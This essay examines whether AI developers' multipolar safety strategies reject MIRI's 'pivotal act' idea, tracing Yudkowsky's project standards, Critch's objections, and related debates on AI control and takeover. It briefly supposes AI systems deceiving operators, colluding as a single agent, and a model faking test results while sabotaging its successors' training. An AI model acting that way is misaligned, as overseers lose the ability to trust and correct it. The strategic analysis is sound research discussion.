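# Do AI developers' safety strategies for a world of many competitors reject the pivotal act?

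## Pivotal acts and the project standards derived from them

In the 2010s the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asked what standards a project would have to meet before anyone could trust it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the fullest answer in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. His severe standards included secrecy about research, security good enough to hold off foreign intelligence services, and a two-year lead over everyone else. They were based on a scenario for a good outcome in which one careful project builds AGI first and uses it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. MIRI's researchers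 called such an intervention a pivotal act.

The industry that has developed since then does not match this account. Several companies compete at the frontier, and their safety strategies are mostly multipolar, meaning they assume that several developers will reach advanced AI and that no single one will stop the rest. These companies still set themselves standards for security, testing and when to hold a model back, and some of these standards resemble the old demands. But if no single project is going to end the danger, rules for how a project should behave need a different justification. Developers rarely mention pivotal acts, so the claim that they reject the idea is an interpretation and needs an argument, starting with what the older plan was and the assumptions behind each of its demands.

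### What counts as a pivotal act

The term dates from 2015, when it got an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend). Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their counterparts, existential catastrophes, make a large negative difference over the same span. At first "pivotal" covered both, so researchers had no precise word for a winning move. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a win or by making one drastically more likely.

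Arbital marks "pivotal act" as a "guarded" term because people have a motive to stretch it. Researchers whose work turns out to matter less than they hoped can nearly always argue that it is still relevant in some roundabout way. Someone who wrote a paper on driverless trucks might claim that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. The entry excludes such arguments because the paper is only one of very many influences and leaves the basic situation unchanged. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't qualify either.

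Few acts qualify as pivotal. One of the entry's examples is an AI that builds a device for scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they would have decades or centuries to work on it instead of having to rush. A card game illustrates the threshold with rough numbers. AI researchers draw from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black ace is one that goes badly. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not, though it is highly desirable.

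By this measure, a policy that made every AI company slightly more careful would not be a pivotal act, however large its expected benefit. The distinction is qualitative, and Arbital concedes that nobody would need it if there were solid numbers for the effect of each intervention. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case, so the definition does not clearly exclude a political route to the same end.

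Most people seem to have learned the term "pivotal act" from context. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the term spread only after 2020, and many then used it for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. One commenter accepted that such a delay can qualify, provided that someone also has a way to turn the added years into a lasting good outcome. Another wanted to drop the term, arguing that safety in complex systems comes mostly from layers of ordinary measures. In a nuclear power plant, for example, engineers intervene at a large share of the points where a failure could start or spread. A defender of the term answered that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without deliberate, major actions. They disagreed about whether many small improvements can be enough,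 and neither offered evidence that would settle it. The nuclear comparison depends on an operator with authority over the whole plant, and competing developers have no such operator.

The best-known illustration comes from a September 2021 conversation between the researchers Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for between three months and two years, and choose not to scale it up far enough to destroy the world. He argued that someone must use that time to do something that keeps the world safe once many others have the code. His example was to "build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs", the processors on which developers train and run AI systems. He said he did not plan to do this. The example was meant to show how much power would be required and how far any sufficient act would lie outside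 politically acceptable options. He had another act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to align. Ngo suggested having AI speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because it would require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail.

### From a good future back to one project

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) connected such an act to the conduct of a project. It worked backwards from a desired outcome, asking for the most likely way it could come about and repeating the question for each answer until it reached something that people can do today.

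MIRI's ultimate goal was a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Its staff thought that very little was known about what that future should look like, and that anyone who hurried to lock in one version of it would make catastrophic mistakes. They concluded that humanity needs a stable period to work this out. MIRI used the term "acute risk period" for the time when some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. It held that this period must end before the stable one can begin, because irreversible decisions made under such pressure would turn out very badly.

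MIRI expected that actors would need a risk-mitigating technology to end the acute risk period, and that AGI would arrive before any other technology capable of ending it. The most likely route was therefore technical work by a task-directed AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this as a system that follows human orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort, unlike a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A project could use such a system to automate only the small set of science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger.

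MIRI wanted this AGI to be minimal, with no more capability than the job requires. *Minimality principle*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, explains that a marginally more powerful first AGI is marginally more dangerous. Developers should therefore choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan looks tamer to an ordinary observer. Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that developers should both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to the minimum.

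This is the first step in the chain that specifies a kind of developer. If someone did build such a system, MIRI expected two factors to be responsible. An "operationally adequate" project would have a technological lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety, and it would understand its own system in detail, including which problem each part was solving and why the parts were safe in combination. MIRI itself worked on the final link, which was to steer research early towards designs that people could understand and align, since most designs would be hard to align without delays of several years.

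Each step in this chain is a judgement of likelihood. MIRI called the chain its "mainline" success scenario and added in a footnote that less probable paths also deserved some resources. Bensinger said the list described what MIRI's staff would be least surprised to see happen, given that things went well. It was not a plan for MIRI itself, which was not trying to build AGI. A developer can consistently accept the first half of the chain, in which the acute risk period has to end before humanity settles its future, and reject the second half, in which one leading project ends that period. The demands on projects all come from the second half.

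Mitchell Porter also raised a political objection in the comments under the 2022 publication of Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*. He said the plan amounts to designing an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone, and then deciding how to use the power. He preferred to work out the theory of a fully benevolent AI before AGI exists and to spread it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first will know what to do. Bensinger replied that the theory would almost certainly not be ready. He thought a lower grade of alignment might be, enough to have an AGI safely carry out a task such as placing two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate. He also thought it misleading to speak of "taking over the world" when everyone dies if nobody acts and the operators aim not to impose their own values. He granted that the risks and moral hazards were serious, whoever ran the system.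 His answer depends on there being no milder remedy, which multipolar strategists dispute. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has raised further objections to even intending to perform a pivotal act.

### Six demands and the premise under each

Yudkowsky wrote his six dimensions for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. He defined four grades for each dimension (token, improving, adequate and excellent), but remarked that he tended to see only two, adequate and not adequate. He set a strict standard for moving from improving to adequate.

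| Dimension | "Improving" | "Adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A contract gives control of the intellectual property to the alignment-aware research group, and not to the board | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands the difficulty and danger of alignment; the board accepts that technical leaders stand ready to erase the disks if it suddenly decides to open-source the AI |
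| Closure | A closed group works inside the project with the leadership's approval | Everyone on the project agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | Staff encrypt data and sign non-disclosure agreements | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without a nonroutine effort; staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs on machines cut off from outside networks, under guard |
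| Common good commitment | Leaders openly favour being nice to people and would release a cancer cure if they could | Leaders commit themselves to something like "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer) and put not harming humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | The safety group's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect some difficulty | A technical lead who has originated deep alignment measures has effectively unlimited influence; the project builds the minimal AGI that can stop the next project from destroying the world |
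| Resources | The project can reach an unusual goal a year or more ahead of the field | The project has a two-year lead on anyone else, and rivals have no obvious way to catch up |

Yudkowsky and MIRI both judged that no project met the standards in 2017. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the obvious candidate based on its resources, but he rated both DeepMind and OpenAI near the bottom on alignment mindset.

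The closure and security standards depend on a claim about timing. In the scenario Yudkowsky considered most probable, a project must spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough for the minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone with the code can remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately. A leak to several governments would therefore be fatal, because at least one would misjudge the alignment problem and each would fear the others. Yudkowsky considered leaked ideas nearly as bad, because he guessed that a rival with the key insights could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

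He described the sequence more fully in a 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said the first three holders of the technology might refrain from turning it up to lethal levels, but the fourth would not. He argued that a project gains little by closing its research only in the last months, because almost all the prerequisites are public by then and a rival needs only three more months. He also did not expect a company to keep a secret that 150 of its employees knew. MIRI had already applied some of this to itself in 2018, when it adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy for much of its research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

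Without that year of extreme danger, the demand would no longer be absolute. If stolen code gave the thief a harmful system but not a world-ending one, or if others could defend themselves, a developer could weigh security against its cost, as firms do with other harms. If the premise is true, every leading developer has to keep its systems secret, which is harder to achieve when there are several. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five equally advanced developers independently has a 90% chance of preventing a leak. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Merging projects does not help either, because, as Yudkowsky noted, combining a project that has adequate closure with one at the improving level produces a project at the improving level.

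The demand for trustworthy command follows largely from the same premise, because a board that votes to publish the system causes the same leak as a successful spy. Yudkowsky's example was Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018 and, as of December 2015, apparently wanted to open-source superhumanly capable AI. This is why the project must be ready to erase the disks. Bensinger later interpreted this to mean that non-technical leaders must not interfere if the technical leaders need to delete a code base or abort the project.

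The argument for common good commitment is different and more speculative. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be far weaker than a true superintelligence and still barely controllable. It could not defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence, and it would have to monitor other AGI projects so intrusively that anyone who wanted more from AGI would find it simpler and safer to run the extra tasks on the original system. The first project's command structure alone could then veto any use of superhuman science and engineering. If its members refused to allow the enhancement of human intelligence, for example, the loss could be permanent. He thought a universe in which 99.9% of sapient beings had no civil rights was plausibly much worse than one that an AI had turned into paperclips, his stock example of a worthless outcome.

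A company that sells AI services alongside its rivals holds no such veto. Its intentions may still matter, but Yudkowsky's argument for this level of commitment does not apply to it. He did extend the argument to milder cases in which AGI spreads under very tight supervision, since some central authority could still forbid dangerous uses. The argument therefore applies to any overseer that might end the acute risk period, including a public one.

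Of the project standards, alignment mindset depends least on there being a single project. Its premise is that alignment is extremely hard and that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a scheme that a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution could carry out successfully, because some of its deep ideas would prove wrong and somebody would have to notice before the disaster. *AGI Ruin* (2022) states the technical goal in minimal terms, as justified belief that a "pivotally useful AGI" will not kill literally everyone. This would be equally difficult for one developer or ten. But Yudkowsky also held that any newly founded project will lack the right mindset unless something extraordinary happens, and on that view each new entrant makes matters worse. He believed that adequacy on this standard essentially required trusting him or his MIRI colleague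 Nate Soares, so outsiders can hardly check whether a project meets it.

The remaining demand, for resources, is really a demand for time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claimed that the careful project normally needs at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least

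*T* + min(*T*/2, 2) years.

The extra time is at least one year if the careless project takes two years, and at least two years if it takes four or more. A two-year lead therefore always covers this minimum but leaves no margin when *T* is four or more. (The summary at the start of the *Six Dimensions* specifies a lead of only a year or more.) The article's evidence is mostly analogies to space probes that nobody can repair after launch and to NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. Yudkowsky also listed probable sources of delay, such as human approval of every major action and extra tools for inspecting the system. None of this evidence comes from measurements of AI development, so the minimum is a planning estimate, which is reasonable if alignment needs much work that a careless rival can skip.

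A two-year lead on anyone else is also a standard that at most one project can meet. Companies can all improve their security and hire better alignment researchers at the same time, but if they all try to get two years ahead, the result is a race. Yudkowsky knew this, and he believed that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been seeking such an advantage until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race".

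A participant in the 2021 chat asked why a handful of coordinated projects could not prevent the catastrophe with an aligned AGI. Yudkowsky answered that aligning a system powerful enough to stop the next group was technically too hard to manage in the three months or two years before that group built its own. He thought some of the leading developers would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology spread beyond them. A multipolar strategy therefore needs a way to deal with the least careful developer, however well the leaders behave. MIRI has lately turned to governments for a solution; its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was the guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

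About a year after the *Six Dimensions* appeared, a commenter asked how they related to policies such as the one Anthropic had just published. Frontier developers have now justified their standards in several ways that don't depend on a single decisive project. One is the race to the top, the claim that a developer that competes on safety pushes its rivals to adopt better practices. Another is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each one. A third is responsible scaling, in which a developer publishes in advance the safeguards it will require as its models reach given levels of capability.

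## What it means to reject a pivotal act, and what must replace it

A developer might have no plan to stop everyone else because it thinks a pivotal act is unnecessary, infeasible or illegitimate, or because it thinks many institutions should share the job. Each of these four reasons contradicts a different step in MIRI's 2017 argument and leaves a different gap for a replacement standard to fill.

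| Rejection | What its holder believes | What its holder still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Many smaller measures can bring the risk down gradually, or many AI systems can keep one another in check | A reason to expect the measures to add up before someone builds a catastrophic system |
| Infeasible | No project could align a powerful enough system in time, or states would stop it first | Another way to end the acute risk period |
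| Illegitimate | No company may take such power over others, even to protect them | An account of who may restrain a reckless developer, and by what means |
| Better done by many | The world needs the outcome, but states and companies should bring it about together | A way to get those institutions to act in time |

One person can hold several of these views, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three of them in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought no single act had to be pivotal, because aligned AI systems can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned system would need for explosive growth. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. He also pointed out that a laboratory with enough hard power to restrict the world's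 computers could dictate anything else it liked, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence.

Christiano agreed that a ban on powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He still thought successful policy was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

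The view that a pivotal act is unnecessary depends heavily on how fast AI improves. One participant in the discussion of *Boundaries, Part 2* (2022) quoted Eli Tyre as saying that people might gain time or safety gradually instead of all at once. Tyre added that this largely depends on whether "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, is hard (fast) or soft (slow). A hard takeoff would leave room only for severe interventions.

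Yudkowsky has a separate objection to the hope that AI systems will check one another. He expects sufficiently intelligent systems to be able to act as a single agent, even when people try to play them off against each other. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated his arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* and listed this one among the points that most divided them.

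### Critch's case against intending the act

Andrew Critch went further than Christiano and argued that a company does harm merely by planning a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he criticized a plan to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He defined force broadly, as anything that violates or threatens private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, threatening them, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get them shut down legally.

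He had heard dozens of people make the same argument for such a plan. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully, and that if the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepted both premises, except that he wanted the second to say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He denied that the conclusion follows, because it also requires assuming that the leading company must do the job alone, at the last minute, with its most powerful system. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

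The rest of his argument concerns what the intention does to an organisation in the years before it could act:

1. The project has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice, and stop cooperating with it.
2. As the staff grows, the sense of a common "us" weakens. New employees with ordinary opinions start to look like possible defectors, so colleagues trust one another less.
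3. People leave, and rival companies learn what the project is willing to do. They fear for their property and even their physical safety.
4. The rivals conclude that the winner will take everything. They race harder and accept more risk.
5. If the project does obtain the technology, its staff feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

Critch offered these steps as predictions and cited no organisation that had tried the plan. They are plausible, though, and they pose a particular problem for the 2017 standards. Yudkowsky wanted a closed project whose members all agreed on secrecy, but Critch expected a group with this mission to become suspicious of its own members and to reveal its purpose through staff turnover. In a follow-up post, he added that such employees would unnerve a chief executive, because someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good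 might leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the employer.

Critch's points about force do not apply to every pivotal act. Arbital gives the example of scanning fifty researchers' brains and running the copies at high speed. This destroys nobody's hardware, and a project planning it would not need staff willing to sabotage competitors, though rivals might still fear a group with so large an advantage.

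He also agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that need no nuclear explosion, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers planning and building them. Invading other people's property is already threatening, and using an AGI to do it adds uncertainty because the AGI might be deceiving its operators.

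Readers replied that advocates of pivotal acts were pessimists who had made no logical error. Someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care gains nothing from hearing that the problem is the United Nations' job. As one reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. On this view, a person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, a sufficiently powerful ruler would need no special technology, and every realistic strategy needs some of both. Critch liked this framing, which makes the dispute about which kind of ability will be scarcer. His post contains little evidence on that question.

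One commenter challenged the second premise, which Critch had accepted. The commenter argued that if the first AGI is safe, its owners could use it to strengthen everyone else's defences, for example by producing vaccines quickly, deterring attackers or helping rivals to reach agreements. Other projects could then continue without causing extinction. The commenter later conceded that a cautious project might fall behind less careful ones because safety takes time and money. This argument rejects the pivotal act more fully than Critch's does, because nobody would need to shut down the other projects, but it works only if defence can keep up with attack.

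### Replacing the act with a process

Critch set out his alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He still wanted humanity to make a large change of course. A "pivotal outcome" is the changed state of the world, and a "pivotal process" is a way of reaching it through many people and institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own territories.

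He asked readers to assume that this outcome would be enough, since his subject was how to reach it. He argued that the process is safer, because the world changes piece by piece rather than all at once, and easier, because nobody has to recruit a team of would-be saboteurs or keep alarming everyone else. He did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused to have its computers monitored. He explained that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient measure would be, and that a vague plan only sounds milder. Other commenters raised problems with the detector. One that is quick to act but imprecise would shut down harmless machines, while one that is slow to act would miss rogue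 AI. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to remain correct forever, but regular updates would give an attacker a way in. One commenter asked what an American system should do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia.

Critch's outline doesn't answer these questions. If many institutions do the work, more people can object to a bad decision, and no single company gains control of the result. But somebody still has to use force, or credibly threaten it, against those who refuse. A pivotal process therefore does more to answer the complaint about who acts than the complaint about coercion.

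Another commenter defended the search for pivotal acts by separating two meanings of "safer". A choice can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many tests, which reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, extra committees and approvals can make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster while giving a careless project time to overtake it. The commenter was willing to choose a process if it proved most promising, but worried that a plan with many layers would hide the one step that success depends on.

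The distinction matters for any company's safety standard because a developer can meet a demanding standard by never releasing a dangerous model, yet someone else's model may still cause a catastrophe. On the other side, a participant in the same thread complained that focusing on decisive acts leaves out questions such as which small shifts, taken together, would change how most developers behave.

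### Whether a weaker act could be enough

Yudkowsky insisted on drastic measures because he believed that no mild use of AI is both safe and sufficient. In *AGI Ruin* he described what a "pivotal weak act" would require. The AI must be weak enough to be safe even if its makers have not aligned it, but still able to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. The act must also be something people cannot already do without AI, since otherwise there would be no reason to wait for the AI.

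He thought nothing meets all these conditions. People cannot solve the problem now because they face opponents of about the same ability. To overcome those opponents, people would need a system that can do things its operators could not have worked out, and such a system would be too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. Letting a language model post well-informed arguments on social media, for instance, would not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He guessed that five other developers would reach that level of capability within two years of the leading one.

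Critch quoted this passage and agreed with it. He concluded from the danger that no single actor should try to bring about the outcome alone, whereas Yudkowsky used it to gauge how well the acting project must have aligned its system. Both conclusions are compatible with the premise, so choosing between them requires comparing the chance of aligning a very powerful system with the chance of getting many institutions to cooperate.

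Yudkowsky's claim that a pivotal act is necessary drew more disagreement from the DeepMind researchers than almost anything else on his list. In summary, they thought the acute risk period has to end, but not through a discrete, unilateral action by a few people. One respondent mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but expected that "an understandable human-timescale strategy" would probably do. Another thought that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might end the danger or at least buy time. A third thought people could end it with the help of narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks), without any AI having dangerous capabilities. The team named two of the underlying disagreements: how powerful a plan has to be to save the world, and whether global cooperation is so difficult that it would need new technology from an AGI. The respondents gave short opinions with little argument,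 so the document is better evidence of what these eight people believed than of whether they were right.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a newer LessWrong post that goes through Yudkowsky's arguments one by one in light of four years of progress in AI, objects that the term "pivotal act" makes readers overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. Helping to persuade policymakers, or aligning the next model in a series, takes different skills from burning all GPUs. Companies now train models on particular kinds of task, and the models improve fastest at those tasks. Developers could therefore train them to review records of other models' behaviour, or to detect when a model cheats on its training goals, before any model can take over the world.

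Several commenters doubted this. One said that nobody knows how to make a model much better in one field without making it better at everything else, and that models are especially poor at the conceptual research alignment needs. Another disagreed, claiming that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Someone replied that these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The second commenter disputed this too, and suggested that today's safe systems could help automate the work that is harder to evaluate.

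The order in which abilities arrive matters most here. Gradual progress helps only if systems become useful enough for safety work before they become too dangerous to use. If they become too dangerous first, developers will reach that point gradually but still have no remedy. A commenter illustrated this with a series of models that all seem harmless, followed by a slightly better one that fakes its test results and secretly interferes with the training of its successors. The good behavior of earlier models doesn't rule this out.

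### MIRI's change of position

MIRI itself no longer relies on a project that saves the world with its own AGI, and now argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. *AGI Ruin* said that people "can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", because processors are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as evidence against that claim, and adds that existing governments could prevent AI development for more than two years if they were serious about it.

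Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress both came to a severe halt across the whole Earth. MIRI now campaigns for something close to such a halt. It still holds that someone must end the acute risk period, but it has changed its mind about who should do so and how.

Many of the demands on developers can still apply after this change. Under a treaty, stolen code and published shortcuts would still be dangerous, because they would help anyone who wanted to break the agreement. Developers would therefore still need secrecy and strong security, but a two-year lead over other projects would no longer serve its purpose. A developer can accept much of MIRI's 2017 list without endorsing a pivotal act, and rejecting the act does not refute the demands on that list.

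### Four cases at the boundary

Suppose a laboratory has an 18-month lead and uses it to disable its rivals' computers. If the effect lasts, this is the standard example of a pivotal act and of what Critch opposed. If the rivals can rebuild within a few years, the laboratory has only delayed them, and it still needs a way to make lasting use of the delay. The lead may also be too short to align the AI system that disables the computers. By Yudkowsky's 2017 formula, 18 months covers the minimum extra time for careful work only if a careless project would have needed three years or less.

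Now suppose the laboratory uses the same lead to pause, working on safety without increasing its model's capabilities until the others catch up. This is not a pivotal act, since a rival could still build a catastrophic system in the nineteenth month. The laboratory has kept one of the 2017 demands, a lead large enough to allow caution, but dropped the action that was supposed to follow. It could justify the lead in another way, for example if the pause yields safety methods it will share with its rivals or a demonstration that persuades governments to act. Without some such purpose, the pause protects the world only from this laboratory's own system.

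A laboratory that lobbies for a treaty comes closest to Critch's pivotal process. The lobbying alone changes the odds too little to count as pivotal, but a treaty that reliably stopped dangerous projects might be a pivotal outcome, and states would decide on it and enforce it. However, Critch counted AI-written media campaigns against competitors as sabotage even when they are legal, so a company that used a very persuasive AI to push a treaty through would not be following a pivotal process. The distinction depends on whether the other parties can still weigh the evidence and refuse, not on whether the method is legal.

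The hardest case is the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it, until its opponents were better off accepting the same bargain.

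Members of such a coalition would see it as a pivotal process, because several governments take part and export controls are an ordinary power of states, but a country outside it would see rivals seeking a decisive advantage. Christiano's warning about how states respond to such a threat would then apply, as would Critch's about fear and racing. The proposal also has a different purpose from MIRI's. Amodei wanted democracies to hold the stronger position when powerful AI arrives, and their companies would keep building it, so a misaligned system could still come from inside the coalition. Someone who supports the entente rejects unilateral action by one company but still accepts using a technological lead to limit what others can do.

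### How to tell whether a developer rejects the act

Critch wrote in 2022 that successful laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "do not seem to espouse" the philosophy he was criticising. His testimony is useful because he knew the field and had talked to people at these laboratories, but a company's staff may hold views that its leaders do not share. The DeepMind researchers who explicitly rejected the pivotal-act framing also said that they were not speaking for DeepMind.

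Silence is much weaker evidence. A company that had no interest in a pivotal act would not mention one. A company that secretly planned one would not mention it either, because the announcement would alarm governments and rivals in just the way Critch described. Yudkowsky has declined to name the act he considers best, and a commenter on Critch's second post guessed that most people who think an act necessary are unwilling to discuss it. In terms of probability, silence favours rejection only to the extent that

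*P*(silence | the developer rejects the act) / *P*(silence | the developer plans one)

is greater than 1, and there is little reason to think the ratio is much greater. A third possibility is that a company's leaders have never considered the question, in which case they have not rejected anything.

Remarks about related subjects are not necessarily rejections of a pivotal act. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default result, though he considers it plausible enough to justify a great deal of work. His view weakens one motive for a pivotal act, but someone who shares it could still want the leading company to disable its rivals, perhaps out of fear of misuse.

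Better evidence that a developer rejects a pivotal act would come from plans and conduct that make little sense for a company preparing to act alone. The developer might explain what it will do once several rivals have systems as strong as its own, support a regulator with the power to stop it along with everyone else, or let outsiders inspect its most secret work. Each of these gives up some of the lead, secrecy or freedom of action that a pivotal act requires. Ordinary product releases are weaker evidence, because a company could sell products to pay for its lead. Research on disabling competitors' hardware, or a strategy that succeeds only if the company gets decisively ahead, would be evidence against rejection.

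"Implicit rejection" is therefore a reasonable description when a developer's stated strategy would be pointless if the developer also intended to stop everyone else. This is an inference about the strategy, so it can be correct even if the developer's leaders privately hope for something different.

### Five tests for a replacement standard

A developer that rejects the act still has to decide how much security, testing and caution is enough. Five questions help to show whether its answer has a justification of its own:

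1. Does the standard name the outcome it should secure?
2. Is its level derived from that outcome?
3. Does it suffice if every developer follows it?
4. Does it say what to do when others do not comply?
5. Would some observation show that it had failed?

The 2017 standards do well on the first question, since they were meant to let one project end the acute risk period without killing everyone. A phrase such as "developing AI responsibly" describes conduct but not what it should achieve.

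They also come with the reasoning behind them, although that reasoning relies on estimates. Anyone who disagrees with the two-year lead or the extreme security can point to the premise that seems wrong and say how the standard should change. Nobody can do that when a company promises "strong" security without saying whom it must keep out or why.

The third question hardly arose in 2017, when only one project had to succeed. It becomes important once a strategy assumes many developers, because small risks from each can add up, and a limit that sounds strict for one company can be far too loose for an industry. If ten developers each hold their chance of causing a catastrophe to 1% a year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 10% in a single year (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

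Rejecting the pivotal act leaves the largest gap in dealing with non-compliance, because the act was Yudkowsky's answer to that problem. A developer may rely on governments, a treaty or defences that make a careless rival less dangerous, and it need not provide these itself. But if its standard is adequate only when some other institution exists and succeeds in restraining other developers, the developer should say so.

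The old standards do badly on the last question. If a project's understanding of alignment was inadequate, the first unmistakable sign might be the catastrophe itself. Developers who release many systems and watch one another's conduct have more opportunities to notice a failure early, but they benefit only if they decide in advance which observations would count as signs of failure. A standard that fails one of the five tests may still do some good, but it can't support the claim that the developer's overall strategy is adequate.

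The second question also helps us recognise an inherited standard, which is one that a developer keeps from the pivotal-act plan without deriving it again. Similar content is only weak evidence that a standard was inherited. For example, both the 2017 plan and a multipolar strategy call for securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Yudkowsky wanted security because one theft during the dangerous year could end the world. A company today might want it because criminals could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, or because the model cost a lot to train. These reasons justify different levels of protection, since a company can weigh security against its cost unless a single theft could end the world.

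To show that a company inherited a demand from earlier writers, one would have to show that the demand's level or form makes sense only on the older premise, and that nobody has given a newer argument for it. A record of how the demand passed from those writers to the company would strengthen the case. Even an inherited demand might be correct, and a developer could supply the missing argument later.

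## The race to the top as a source of safety standards

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sees its role as starting a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim as to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He has not laid the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. A safety-minded developer has to work at the frontier, because companies do not copy a developer that has fallen behind.
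2. Customers, staff, journalists and regulators reward safety work that they can see.
3. Rivals adopt the same practices to avoid losing those rewards.
4. Once several companies follow a practice, governments can require it of everyone, and it becomes a legal floor.

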